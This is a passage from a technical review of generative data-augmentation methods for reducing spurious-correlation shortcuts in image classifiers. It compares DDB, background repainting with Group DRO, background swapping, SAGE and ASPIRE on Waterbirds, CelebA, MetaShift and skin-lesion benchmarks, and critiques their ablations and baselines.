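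Selecting images by low loss works less well on CelebA, where only the blond class is skewed. Of the 12,000 non-blond people selected for repainting, 5,125 were women, and making them blond adds more blond women, who are already common. Parast and colleagues report that group labels help. When they controlled how many blond men and non-blond women they added, worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 87.1%. The best result used 2,000 of each and was still 1.2 points below DFR. Raising the number of blond men to 4,000 did not improve the result.

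### Pruning and the choice of example images

The two checks discarded a large share of the generated pictures:

| Repainting | Selected | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird to waterbird | 1,300 | 531 | 769 |
| waterbird to landbird | 1,112 | 393 | 719 |
| other hair to blond | 12,000 | 7,439 | 4,561 |
| blond to other hair | 2,000 | 869 | 1,131 |
| cat to dog | 400 | 134 | 266 |
| dog to cat | 400 | 299 | 101 |

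(Parast and colleagues print 120,000 for the third row, but their group counts add up to 12,000, and their class-balanced version of CelebA has only 24,267 people with other hair.)

Three-quarters of the attempts to repaint dogs as cats failed, because many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the picture. On CelebA, the segmentation tool often found no hair because the person was bald or wore a hat. Pruning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 4.1 on CelebA and 0.6 on MetaShift. The MetaShift gain amounts to one or two test images, even though pruning discarded more than half of the generated pictures there. Many bad examples evidently did little harm to a classifier trained on all of them.

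The number of example images behind each new word had a larger effect on Waterbirds:

| Example images | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures discarded | 1,018 | 818 | 804 | 737 | 782 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 88.9 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 90.3 |

Learned words helped at every number of examples tried, but only the setting with 30 examples reached the headline score. There is no obvious reason why 10 more examples should lower the score by 2.7 points, or 17 birds. The score more likely depends on which examples were used and on chance in training the word. The four settings with a learned word average 90.9%, which is 2.0 points below DFR.

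Parast and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 93.0%, but this does not reflect that variation, because their three runs repeated only the final retraining. All three presumably used the same learned words and generated pictures.

### Two Waterbirds scores for one method

Yadav and colleagues, whose own method repaints the background instead of the bird, list DDB's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 88.37%, with a standard deviation of 1.8. They do not say where the figure comes from or mention the difference from 93.0%. Their other results for DDB also differ from the original paper's:

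| | Parast and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 88.37 ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds, average | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 94.2 ± 0.5 |
| MetaShift, worst group | 81.2 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 2.2 |
| MetaShift, average | 81.3 ± 0.2 | 79.3 ± 0.1 |

The lower figures almost certainly come from a rerun. Yadav and colleagues also report 80.9% for DDB on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. They must have run DDB there themselves, because they defined their own subset of NICO++ and Parast and colleagues did not test on it. It would have been natural to run it on the other two datasets as well. However, some rows in their table are not reruns, since their ERM and LISA results on Waterbirds and MetaShift match those in *Decompose-and-Compose* to the last decimal, including the standard deviations.

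What they did differently is unknown, but DDB leaves a lot of room for variation. The official code repository, ArianYp/DDB, links to trained ERM networks, but users train the new words themselves with a command it provides. Its example command for Waterbirds repaints 1,000 landbirds instead of 1,300. The retraining example combines the Waterbirds network and loss weights with the CelebA dataset, so users have to work out the right settings from the supplement.

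New words alone could explain much of the gap. The rerun's score is close to the 88.9% that Parast and colleagues got without learned words, and its larger spread would make sense if each run generated new pictures. The rerun also had a higher average accuracy on Waterbirds but a lower worst-group accuracy, as one would expect if the repainted images had less influence on the network. The test images are unlikely to be the cause, since both teams appear to have used the standard test set.

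Luo and colleagues list DDB at 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA. These figures match the published ones exactly, including the standard deviations, so they are almost certainly quoted and do not confirm the original result.

Whether DDB improves on DaC depends on which of DDB's two scores is used. In Yadav and colleagues' table, DaC scores 92.4% on Waterbirds, 4.0 points above DDB, and 78.3% on MetaShift, level with DDB. On Waterbirds, DDB ties with DFR if the original score is used and trails it by about 4 points if the rerun is used.

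## Repainting the background and adding group-robust training

Unlike Diffusion Driven Balancing, which replaces the bird, the method Yadav and colleagues published in July 2026 replaces the scene around it. The method also trains the network to give the same bird similar features in every scene. It scored 92.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as DFR's 92.3%, and 81.7% on MetaShift, well above DFR's 72.8%. It is doubtful how much the generated images contributed to these scores. When the researchers gave the images to Group DRO without the feature-matching stage, it scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% they list for Group DRO on real images.

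### Four new scenes for every bird

Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text description, draws a box around the bird, and the Segment Anything Model turns the box into a pixel mask. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model for inpainting, then repaints everything outside the mask, once for each of four fixed prompts (ocean, lake, mountains and forest on Waterbirds). Finally, the researchers paste the original bird back through a slightly shrunken and blurred mask, and discard any picture in which the detector no longer finds a bird.

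Because the bird itself is real, a failed edit usually spoils only the background label and not the class label.

The network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, first trains on these pictures without class labels. Each batch contains two generated pictures of each of B birds, 2B in all. For picture m, whose partner p(m) shows the same bird in another scene, the contrastive loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(m,\,p(m))/\tau}}{\sum_{n\neq m}e^{s(m,\,n)/\tau}},$$

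where s is the cosine similarity of two pictures' features after a small extra network has reduced them to 128 numbers, and τ is 0.2. The loss is low when a picture resembles its partner much more than it resembles the rest of the batch. A picture whose similarity is 0.4 below the partner's adds only about a seventh as much to the sum.

Ordinary contrastive training makes the two views by cropping or recolouring one photograph, so both show the same background and the network can use it to match them. That would fail here because the two views show different scenes. Only two of the six possible pairs of scenes (ocean with lake, mountain with forest) agree on land or water, so two views of the same bird agree a third of the time, while unrelated pictures agree about half the time. However, the loss rewards matching by anything else that stays constant, including the bird's pose and its position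 in the frame, which are poor guides to its species.

Yadav and colleagues then fine-tune the model for six epochs using class and group labels. A sampler draws equally from all groups throughout. The group weights stay equal for the first two epochs, and Group DRO adjusts them for the other four. The paper calls the first phase an ERM warm-up, but with a balanced sampler it amounts to group reweighting. The learning rate is 0.0001 for the new last layer, 0.00005 for the final block of the network and 0.00001 for the earlier layers, so that fine-tuning does not overwrite the features from the contrastive stage.

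### Scores and their spreads

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the paper, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| DaC | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

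On Waterbirds, the new method's lead over DFR is about one image out of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, and it depends on which DFR result is used. Parast and colleagues list DFR at 92.9%, which would put DFR ahead. The new method also uses more labels than DFR, because it needs the background label of every training image as well as the validation labels.

On MetaShift, the method clearly outperforms DFR, by 8.9 points. The test contexts are new, so rebalancing can do little to help. The method's lead over DaC, which uses no generator, is 3.4 points, or about seven of the 201 cat images in the test set.

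Yadav and colleagues took foxes and wolves from NICO++, a large collection of objects photographed in different contexts. Both animals appear in training on grass, on rock, near water and in a general outdoor context, and the test photographs show them in autumn scenes or dim light. Context isn't much of a shortcut in this training set, since guessing the animal from context alone would be right on 63% of the 2,006 images, compared with 55% for always answering "wolf". The task therefore mostly tests how well a classifier recognizes the animals in unfamiliar surroundings.

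The 0.1-point lead over DFR there is too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest test group, foxes in dim light, has 113 images, so each image accounts for 0.9 points, and the standard error at this accuracy is 3.1 points. The runs also differ from one another by nearly 4 points.

Yadav and colleagues kept autumn and dim light out of the FLUX prompts, so they argue that any gain must reflect features that ignore the background. But they chose the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on 115 validation images from those same two contexts. Only 20 of these show foxes in dim light, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points of that group's accuracy. DFR benefits from the validation set more directly because it fits its last layer to such images, although a balanced subset contains only 80 images.

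### What the ablation separates

On Waterbirds, the researchers removed one component at a time:

| Version | Worst group | Average | Loss in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 | 95.4 | |
| No contrastive stage | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| No warm-up | 87.7 | 93.3 | 4.8 |
| One learning rate for all layers | 85.8 | 92.2 | 6.7 |

Although the contrastive stage is the method's main idea, removing it reduces accuracy the least, with about 19 more birds misclassified. That difference is a little under two standard errors, assuming the two networks' mistakes are independent. Removing the layer-wise learning rates has more than twice the effect. A network trained with those rates but without the contrastive stage beat one trained with the contrastive stage but without the rates by 3.8 points.

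The two largest losses may be due more to tuning than to the components. Yadav and colleagues do not describe searching again for the best single learning rate after removing the layer-wise ones. If 0.0001 is too high for the early layers of a ResNet-50, a lower rate throughout might recover much of the 6.7 points. The effect of the warm-up is surprisingly large, because Group DRO normally starts from equal weights and removing the warm-up only lets them change two epochs sooner. The researchers attribute this to the weights shifting towards noisy rare examples before the last layer has settled. The ablation figures are means over three seeds without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether one bad run pulled an average down.

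None of these versions trains on real images only. The Group DRO baseline, which reaches 91.6%, does, but it presumably lacked the warm-up and layer-wise rates, since the paper presents them as parts of the new method. The extra images and the different training recipe could therefore both contribute to the 2-point deficit of the version without the contrastive stage.

The comparison lacks a control that uses the same balanced sampler, warm-up and learning rates on the real training images alone. A score of 92% for that control would mean that the generated images lowered accuracy when used as ordinary training data, and that the contrastive stage only made up for the loss. If the control scored 86% instead, the generated images would have helped by 3 or 4 points, and the listed Group DRO baseline would have scored higher because of better settings. Either result is plausible, because Sagawa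 and colleagues found that Group DRO depends heavily on regularization. Luo and colleagues ran a comparable control for last-layer retraining, with equal numbers of real and generated images.

Two further runs would take little compute. Keeping the group weights equal for all six epochs would test whether Group DRO adds anything beyond balanced sampling. Contrastive training on ordinary crops of the real photographs would test whether the new scenes matter in that stage or whether any extra pretraining on birds would work as well.

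### Which background label does a generated image get?

Group DRO needs a group label for every picture, including the generated ones. According to the paper's text, the prompt determines the group, so a landbird from a land photograph counts as "landbird on water" once FLUX has put it on a lake. The paper's table of group sizes doesn't match this, because every Waterbirds group in it is exactly five times its original size, as if each generated picture had stayed in its source photograph's group. The last column below shows the group sizes the text implies, with two land and two water scenes for each bird.

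| Group | Real | Real plus generated, as printed | Real plus generated, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 17,490 | 10,862 |
| landbird on water | 184 | 920 | 7,548 |
| waterbird on land | 56 | 280 | 2,204 |
| waterbird on water | 1,018 | 5,090 | 3,166 |

The printed Waterbirds figures may be planned totals, since they leave no room for failed detections or discarded pictures. The NICO++ figures are clearly real counts, and they point the same way. They include 1,822 foxes on grass. With one grass scene per fox, labelling by prompt could give at most 1,301. (In the MetaShift table, the two cat rows seem to have changed places, because 231 photographs of cats with sofas cannot yield 1,708 pictures.)

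Perhaps only the tables group pictures by origin, and the training code groups them by prompt. If the code also uses origin, the method works quite differently. The balanced sampler draws a quarter of its pictures from "waterbird on land", which contains all the waterbirds in the training set if pictures are grouped by prompt. If they are grouped by origin, the sampler repeats the same 56 birds, in five scenes each, and the network can memorize them much as it can under plain reweighting.

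One advantage of labelling by origin is that a fifth of every group is real, so balanced sampling also balances the real images. Labelling by prompt leaves the two rare groups only about 2.5% real and the two common ones 32%. Real images with land backgrounds would then still nearly always show landbirds in a batch. A network that can recognize a FLUX background could keep using the old shortcut wherever the background looks real, and all the test images are real. To prevent this, Qraitem and colleagues split each group by source when they combined Group DRO with mixed real and synthetic data, but Yadav and colleagues do not split groups this way.

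### Generated images fed directly to Group DRO

*ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison by adding generated images to the training sets of several existing methods, including Group DRO. Its images leave out the features that mislead the classifier. It compares them with images from two general augmentation methods, by Azizi and colleagues and by Gowal and colleagues, that do not target those features. The third dataset is the dogs from SpuCo Animals.

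| Images added to Group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.4 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Azizi and colleagues' method | 88.2 | 85.6 | 71.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues' method | 91.6 | 89.8 | 76.3 |
| ASPIRE | 92.8 | 90.1 | 78.7 |

Adding generated images that repeat the usual combinations lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 3 points on every dataset, even though training used Group DRO to counteract the skew. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a generator conditioned on skewed data reproduces the skew. Targeted images raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, equivalent to classifying nine more waterbirds and two more blond men correctly. The baselines for these two datasets match the widely quoted scores in Basu and colleagues' table, so the gains probably compare a new run with an old published one. The 3.3-point gain on SpuCo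 dogs is more persuasive.

Ghosh and colleagues added only as many generated pictures as there were rare images, 240 on Waterbirds, while Yadav and colleagues added about 19,000, which made up four-fifths of their training set. This high proportion may be one reason for the lower score of 89.6%, since training mostly on FLUX scenery puts less pressure on the network to fit real scenery.

Qraitem and colleagues found that synthetic pretraining gave Group DRO a much larger gain, 13 points, but they averaged it over bias ratios of up to 99.9%. *SYNAuG* (2023) instead added Group DRO to a network already trained with synthetic images, which improved some fairness measures but not others. At ordinary levels of bias, the ASPIRE results suggest that well-targeted images add one to three points to Group DRO's performance and that poorly targeted ones subtract about three.

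### Swapping real backgrounds with ordinary training

A simpler method reaches the same level on Waterbirds without Group DRO or a contrastive stage. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) cut each bird out, fill the hole, and paste the bird onto the background of another training photograph. They train with plain ERM on these composites. To find the birds, they train a small detector on 287 images with the bird marked by hand on a coarse grid.

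Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when backgrounds were drawn at random from the whole training set, without background labels, and 93.8% when labels were used to draw land and water equally often. The only generator is a GAN that fills the bird-shaped holes. Replacing its output with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so most of the benefit came from recombining parts of real images.

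Unlike Yadav and colleagues, they train only on composites and leave out the original, skewed pictures, where the old shortcut still works. Each bird can also appear against thousands of backgrounds instead of four.

Swapping backgrounds suits Waterbirds unusually well because the dataset's images are themselves pasted composites, so the new images are almost exactly like those in the test set. In ordinary photographs, the light and shadow on an object match its surroundings. Pasted composites would look less like those test images, and repainting with a diffusion model might help more.

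Roder and Schweighofer report 90.7% for DFR and 82.2% for Group DRO. They stopped training by average validation accuracy for all these methods, which probably lowered the Group DRO score, so the 11-point gap between swapping and Group DRO overstates the advantage of swapping. Their other experiment gives stronger evidence for swapping, which still scored 92.2% after they removed both rare groups from the training data, while Group DRO fell to 27.6% and DFR to 15.1%. As in Basu and colleagues' tests at 99.9% bias, there were no rare-group examples left to reweight, but here the missing combinations came almost entirely from the benchmark's own photographs.

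## Generation without group labels: SAGE and ASPIRE

SAGE, which Luo and colleagues published in September 2026, and the older method ASPIRE are for cases where nobody knows what misleads the classifier, whereas repainting or swapping backgrounds requires knowing that the background does. SAGE clusters the training images and generates more images for the small clusters. Without group labels, it scored 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, the best label-free results in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Most of its gain over ERM comes from refitting the last layer on a few hundred generated images. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it scores lower than DFR, which refits the last layer on real images.

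### Clusters in place of groups

Luo and colleagues first turn every training image into a vector with CLIP, then cluster the vectors separately within each class. Their clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, uses typical images as cluster centres and determines the number of clusters automatically. Pictures of waterbirds in forests look alike, so they should fall into the same cluster even though nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

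Luo and colleagues then fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the training images with LoRA. Each cluster gets an invented word, and the model learns to generate the cluster's images from a prompt that combines the class name with that word. Because all waterbirds share the same class name, the model has to associate the invented word with whatever sets the cluster apart, such as a forest background. In their examples, changing the invented word changes the background on Waterbirds and the person's gender on CelebA.

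The clusters are very fine, so SAGE merges those of the same class whose invented words have similar vectors. Two clusters merge if their similarity exceeds β times the average for their class, with β set to 2.5 on Waterbirds and 4.0 on the other two datasets. If A merges with B and B with C, all three become one cluster.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 180 | 1,089 | 113 |
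| Merged clusters | 39 | 47 | 22 |
| Purity of the clusters | 93.7% | 98.2% | 72.5% |
| Purity with one cluster per class | 86.0% | 58.0% | 63.2% |

Purity is the share of images whose spurious attribute matches the most common one in their cluster. Luo and colleagues calculated it afterwards, on the training and validation images together, and present the figures for Waterbirds and CelebA as evidence that the clusters follow the spurious attribute. The last row gives the baseline purity without clustering, calculated from the group counts. On CelebA, the clusters separate men from women almost perfectly. On Waterbirds, they exceed the baseline by less than 8 points, and when DINOv2, another general-purpose image network, replaces CLIP, purity is 86.9%, barely above the baseline.

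These figures also describe the clusters before merging, but the merged clusters determine what SAGE generates. Merging 180 clusters into 39 could easily group some waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water.

### Which images SAGE generates

SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains and favours small clusters. Suppose that a word t belongs to the merged cluster G, which has N(G) real images and |G| words. Each new image then uses that word with probability

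$$P(t)=\frac{1}{|G|}\cdot\frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'}1/N(G')},$$

where the sum runs over the merged clusters of all classes. A merged cluster's share of the new images is inversely proportional to its size, and its words divide that share equally. For a made-up training set of 1,150 images in three merged clusters, the formula gives:

| Merged cluster | Words | Real images | Share of new images | New images | Total |
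|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds in forests | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 37 | 1,037 |
| waterbirds at sea | 1 | 100 | 32.3% | 371 | 471 |
| waterbirds in forests | 2 | 50 | 64.5% | 742 | 792 |

Without merging, the waterbirds in forests would count as two clusters of 25 and together receive 88% of the new images. But the rule depends only on cluster size, so fifty landbirds in an unusual pose would get as many new images as fifty waterbirds in forests.

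On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues estimate that the new images raise the share of images showing landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6%, and waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. They inferred these figures from the source clusters and did not label the generated images. If the estimate is right, about 63% of the generated images have a misleading background, compared with 5% of the real ones.

A ResNet-50 then trains on the mixture of real and generated images with plain ERM. Finally, SAGE freezes the network's features and refits the last layer on a separate synthetic set, with 16 images from each merged cluster on Waterbirds and CelebA and 6 on MetaShift. This set replaces the balanced validation images that DFR uses, but balance across merged clusters does not guarantee balance across the true groups.

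### SAGE against other label-free methods

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Luo and colleagues list. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained network relied on, then trains the network further so that it has to find other cues. DISC is the method from *Discover and Cure*.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2 ± 4.2 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 64.2 ± 3.3 |
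| MaskTune | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 78.0 ± 1.2 | 66.3 ± 6.3 |
| DISC | 88.7 ± 0.4 | not listed | 73.5 ± 1.4 |
| SAGE | 89.5 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 1.8 |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 72.8 ± 0.6 |

SAGE leads the best label-free baseline by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. The Waterbirds lead amounts to about five images of waterbirds on land. However, the baseline on Waterbirds, DISC, did use group labels for that dataset. *Discover and Cure* states that DISC gave the minority group extra weight there because the imbalance was so extreme. SAGE leads MaskTune by 3.1 points on Waterbirds.

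DISC is also a generative method, although Luo and colleagues group it with the non-generative ones. It uses Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures of each of 224 concepts, such as beds and bamboo. It then finds the concepts that the network associates with a class more strongly in some parts of the data than in others, and blends pictures of them into training images of the other class. For example, if the network associates beds with cats, DISC blends beds into pictures of dogs.

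The comparison leaves out EVaLS, the label-free retraining method that scored 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. SAGE beats EVaLS by 0.4 points on CelebA, which is less than the effect of classifying one more of the 180 blond men correctly. However, unlike EVaLS, SAGE needs no validation images.

### What each stage adds

Both of SAGE's stages use generated images, and Luo and colleagues tested them separately:

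| Training images | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | as trained | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| real and generated | as trained | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| real | refitted on synthetic images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| real and generated | refitted on synthetic images | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

The mixture adds 4.3 to 6.1 points to ERM, and about as much again if the last layer is refitted afterwards. Refitting accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total gain on Waterbirds, 85% on CelebA and 60% on MetaShift. On CelebA, refitting on 752 synthetic images therefore contributed far more to the gain than the 162,770 generated images in the mixture.

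The mixture does surprisingly little on Waterbirds, where it raises the share of images with a misleading background from 5% to about 34%. Qraitem and colleagues' argument about mixed training sets may explain this. The background predicts the correct bird in 95% of the real images and the wrong bird in about 63% of the generated ones. A network that could tell real images from generated ones could therefore classify about 79% of the mixture correctly using only the background and the image source, and would fail on real test images with misleading backgrounds. Refitting the last layer on synthetic images alone removes the advantage of combining these two cues.

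Chance may also have affected the mixture's gain. Luo and colleagues used one fixed random seed for this test, and their ERM runs on Waterbirds have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, almost the same as the gain.

### Fine-tuning, sampling and volume

Adding the same number of images from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, prompted only with the class name, gave 70.5% on Waterbirds (2.7 points below ERM), 44.1% on CelebA (0.5 below) and 65.6% on MetaShift (1.4 above). These generic images therefore did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA, the two benchmarks with a rare group.

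On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator but varied how it chose clusters:

| Images added to the real ones | Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| none | 73.2 |
| generator without fine-tuning | 70.5 |
| fine-tuned, clusters in their original proportions | 75.6 |
| fine-tuned, all clusters equally | 76.1 |
| fine-tuned, small clusters favoured | 77.5 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 5.1 of the 7.0 points between the generic images and SAGE's, and favouring small clusters accounts for only 1.9. Even training with images that repeat the original skew scored above ERM. This is odd if the images are meant to correct the skew, and it differs from the ASPIRE experiments, where images that repeated the usual combinations lowered worst-group accuracy. The differences between runs are so small that the order of the three sampling rules could be due to chance.

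Adding a quarter as many generated images as real ones lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 65.9%. Adding half as many left it at 73.2%, and adding an equal number raised it to 77.5%. Luo and colleagues take this as support for using equal numbers, but they did not test larger numbers or explain why adding fewer images would lower accuracy. Basu and colleagues, who trained on generated images separately from real ones, found that the number of generated images hardly mattered.

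The score also depends on the size of the synthetic set used for the last layer. With features from real images only, 8, 12 and 16 images per merged cluster gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% on Waterbirds, and 80.2%, 82.6% and 79.5% on CelebA. The main results use 16, although 12 scored higher on both datasets. This fits Luo and colleagues' statement that they fixed the number beforehand without looking at test results. The standard deviation of 0.1 on Waterbirds therefore understates how much the score depends on arbitrary choices.

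### Real images for the last layer

Refitting the last layer brings most of the gain, so the most important control is to refit it on real images instead. The table compares the options, all of which use features from a network trained only on real images. The simplified DFR is Luo and colleagues' own version, and the full DFR is the published method.

| Images for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
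|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| real training images, balanced by cluster | 80.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| synthetic images, balanced by cluster | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| real validation images, simplified DFR | 89.7 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| real validation images, full DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |

The second and third rows use the same merged clusters and the same number of images from each. Using real training images gave 60% of the gain over ERM that synthetic images gave on Waterbirds, 70% on CelebA and 40% on MetaShift. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the clustering, which needs no generator.

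The synthetic images still have an advantage of 5 to 11 points. Luo and colleagues attribute it to chance in which real images are selected, because balancing keeps only a few from each large cluster. DFR reduces that effect by averaging over repeated draws, but this control used only one draw.

Another likely reason is that the network has already trained on the real images and may have memorized them, so their features are a poor guide to how it treats new images. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect with group-balanced real images. Refitting on training images gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for held-out validation images. These gaps of 2.7 and 7.6 points are more than half of the synthetic set's advantage on the same datasets. Real images set aside before training would also be new to the network, so clustering those would be a fairer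 test, although on Waterbirds it would use up some of the 56 waterbirds on land.

### A weak DFR baseline on CelebA

Luo and colleagues also report that synthetic images outperform real validation images on CelebA, 82.6% to 62.8% at the best synthetic set size. The 62.8% is 25.5 points below the published DFR score. Their simplified version of DFR fits the last layer once, without the L1 penalty or the averaging over repeated draws. They used this version for both real and synthetic images, so the comparison is consistent, but the simplified method no longer works well with real images.

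The omissions probably matter more on CelebA than on Waterbirds because a single draw discards far more of the data. A draw on CelebA keeps 182 of the 8,535 validation images of women with other hair colours, or 2%, whereas a draw on Waterbirds keeps 28% of the landbirds. A different starting network is a less likely cause, since full DFR stayed between 85.6% and 88.3% on CelebA when Kirichenko and colleagues varied their network's training settings. The best synthetic set trails full DFR by 5.7 points.

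The same baseline also affects Luo and colleagues' test of whether the mixture improves the network's features. They refitted the last layer on the real validation images twice, once with features from a network trained on real images and once with features from a network trained on the mixture. The mixture raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 18.5 on CelebA and 7.9 on MetaShift, and they conclude that the features improved substantially on CelebA and MetaShift.

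The 18.5-point CelebA gain cannot be an improvement on full DFR, because adding it to full DFR's 88.3% would exceed 100%. It seems almost certain that the gain starts from the simplified version's 62.8% and ends at 81.3%, which is 7 points below full DFR with ordinary features. The mixture may have made the features better suited to a fit without a penalty, but not more informative about hair. Repeating the test with full DFR would settle this, and the gain there could be at most 11.7 points. The MetaShift result is more convincing, since adding 7.9 points to 69.5% gives 77.4%, 4.6 points above the published DFR score.

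### Computing cost

Fine-tuning the generator on RTX 4090s took about 16 GPU-hours for Waterbirds, 128 for CelebA and 8 for MetaShift. Generating the images for the mixture took another 1, 24 and 0.5 hours, respectively. Luo and colleagues describe the mixture as adding only 6% to 16% to the generator's compute, which is correct for someone who has already decided to fine-tune a generator. Compared with using no generator, the whole process adds about 17, 152 and 8.5 GPU-hours. DFR's retraining on Waterbirds takes 4 minutes.

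Labelling by hand can take less work than SAGE if somebody knows what to label. At ten seconds an image, one person could mark the background in all 1,199 Waterbirds validation images in under three and a half hours. Full DFR would then score higher than SAGE. On CelebA, finding the 182 blond men among the 3,056 blond people in the validation set would take about eight and a half hours. SAGE is easier to justify when the shortcut is unknown or too subtle to label at a glance.

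### Skin lesions and scores below 50

Medical images often have shortcuts of this kind. Luo and colleagues tested SAGE on skin photographs from the ISIC collection, where the classifier must tell melanoma from benign lesions. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, given here as a percentage. Random guessing would score 50%.

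| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | 36.4 ± 0.9 |
| ERM with ordinary augmentation | 38.9 ± 1.5 |
| DISC | 55.1 ± 2.3 |
| SAGE | 57.8 ± 3.3 |

Scores below 50 are possible because the test set reverses the shortcuts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artifacts in the photographs, including hair, rulers, ink marks and dark corners. They then split the images into "trap sets", in which the artifacts' correlations with the diagnosis are stronger than usual and reverse between training and testing. If rulers appear mostly with melanomas in training but mostly with benign lesions in the test set, a network that relies on rulers will rank those benign lesions above the melanomas and do worse than chance.

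The test therefore measures reliance on artifacts more than skill at diagnosis. Reversing Group DRO's rankings would give an AUROC of 63.6, higher than SAGE's, but only because the reversed classifier would exploit the artifacts in the test set. SAGE's score of 57.8 means it mostly avoided relying on the artifacts and learned a little about lesions.

The 21-point gap to Group DRO mainly reflects the labels that Group DRO received. *Discover and Cure*, the source of the baseline scores, gave it labels only for hair, so its objective did not discourage using the other six artifacts. Group DRO also had just 1,826 training images. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) formed groups from the diagnosis and every combination of the seven artifacts, and tuned Group DRO on trap sets with 12,360 training images. Group DRO scored 68, compared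 with 58 for ERM. Replacing the skin around each test lesion with random noise raised Group DRO to 74, and raised ERM above 72 with no change to its training. The datasets differ, so these scores cannot be compared directly with SAGE's, but they show that Group DRO can help in skin lesion classification when its groups cover the actual shortcuts.

DISC is the more informative comparison because neither it nor SAGE used group labels on this task. SAGE leads by 2.7 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference, about 2.3 points. This standard error reflects the spread over three runs of each method and excludes the sampling error from the 618 test images.

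### ASPIRE: finding the shortcut by editing

SAGE never identifies the shortcut in words. ASPIRE does, by editing training images and checking which edits change the classifier's answer. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of dog sleds, which ImageNet photographs nearly always show with dogs:

1. Train an ERM network and take a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. Have a captioning model describe each one, for example as a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow.
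3. Have GPT-4 list the objects other than the class itself (man, dogs), name the background (snow) and suggest a contrasting one (desert).
4. Erase one object at a time, or replace the background. If the network then gets the class wrong, record the missing feature as a suspected shortcut and keep the edited image.
5. For the three most frequent suspects in each class, use the edited images to teach Stable Diffusion a new word for the class, and generate more images with it.
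6. Add these to the training images.

If a network stops recognizing a sled when the dogs are removed from the image, it was relying on the dogs. ASPIRE can detect such reliance without group labels, but on Waterbirds and CelebA, Ghosh and colleagues used group labels to match the number of added images to the number of rare ones.

The generation step raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over nine training methods and four datasets, from 65.8% when training used only the edited images to 71.8% with the full procedure. Leaving out the background edits lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, and leaving out the object edits lowered it by 1.2.

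The table gives worst-group accuracy for four training methods with and without ASPIRE's images. Just Train Twice trains an ERM network, then trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first misclassified.

| Training method | Waterbirds, alone | With ASPIRE | CelebA, alone | With ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 | 78.7 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 90.2 | 81.1 | 85.7 |
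| Group subsampling | 88.9 | 90.7 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| DFR on training images | 81.7 | 85.3 | 80.5 | 85.5 |

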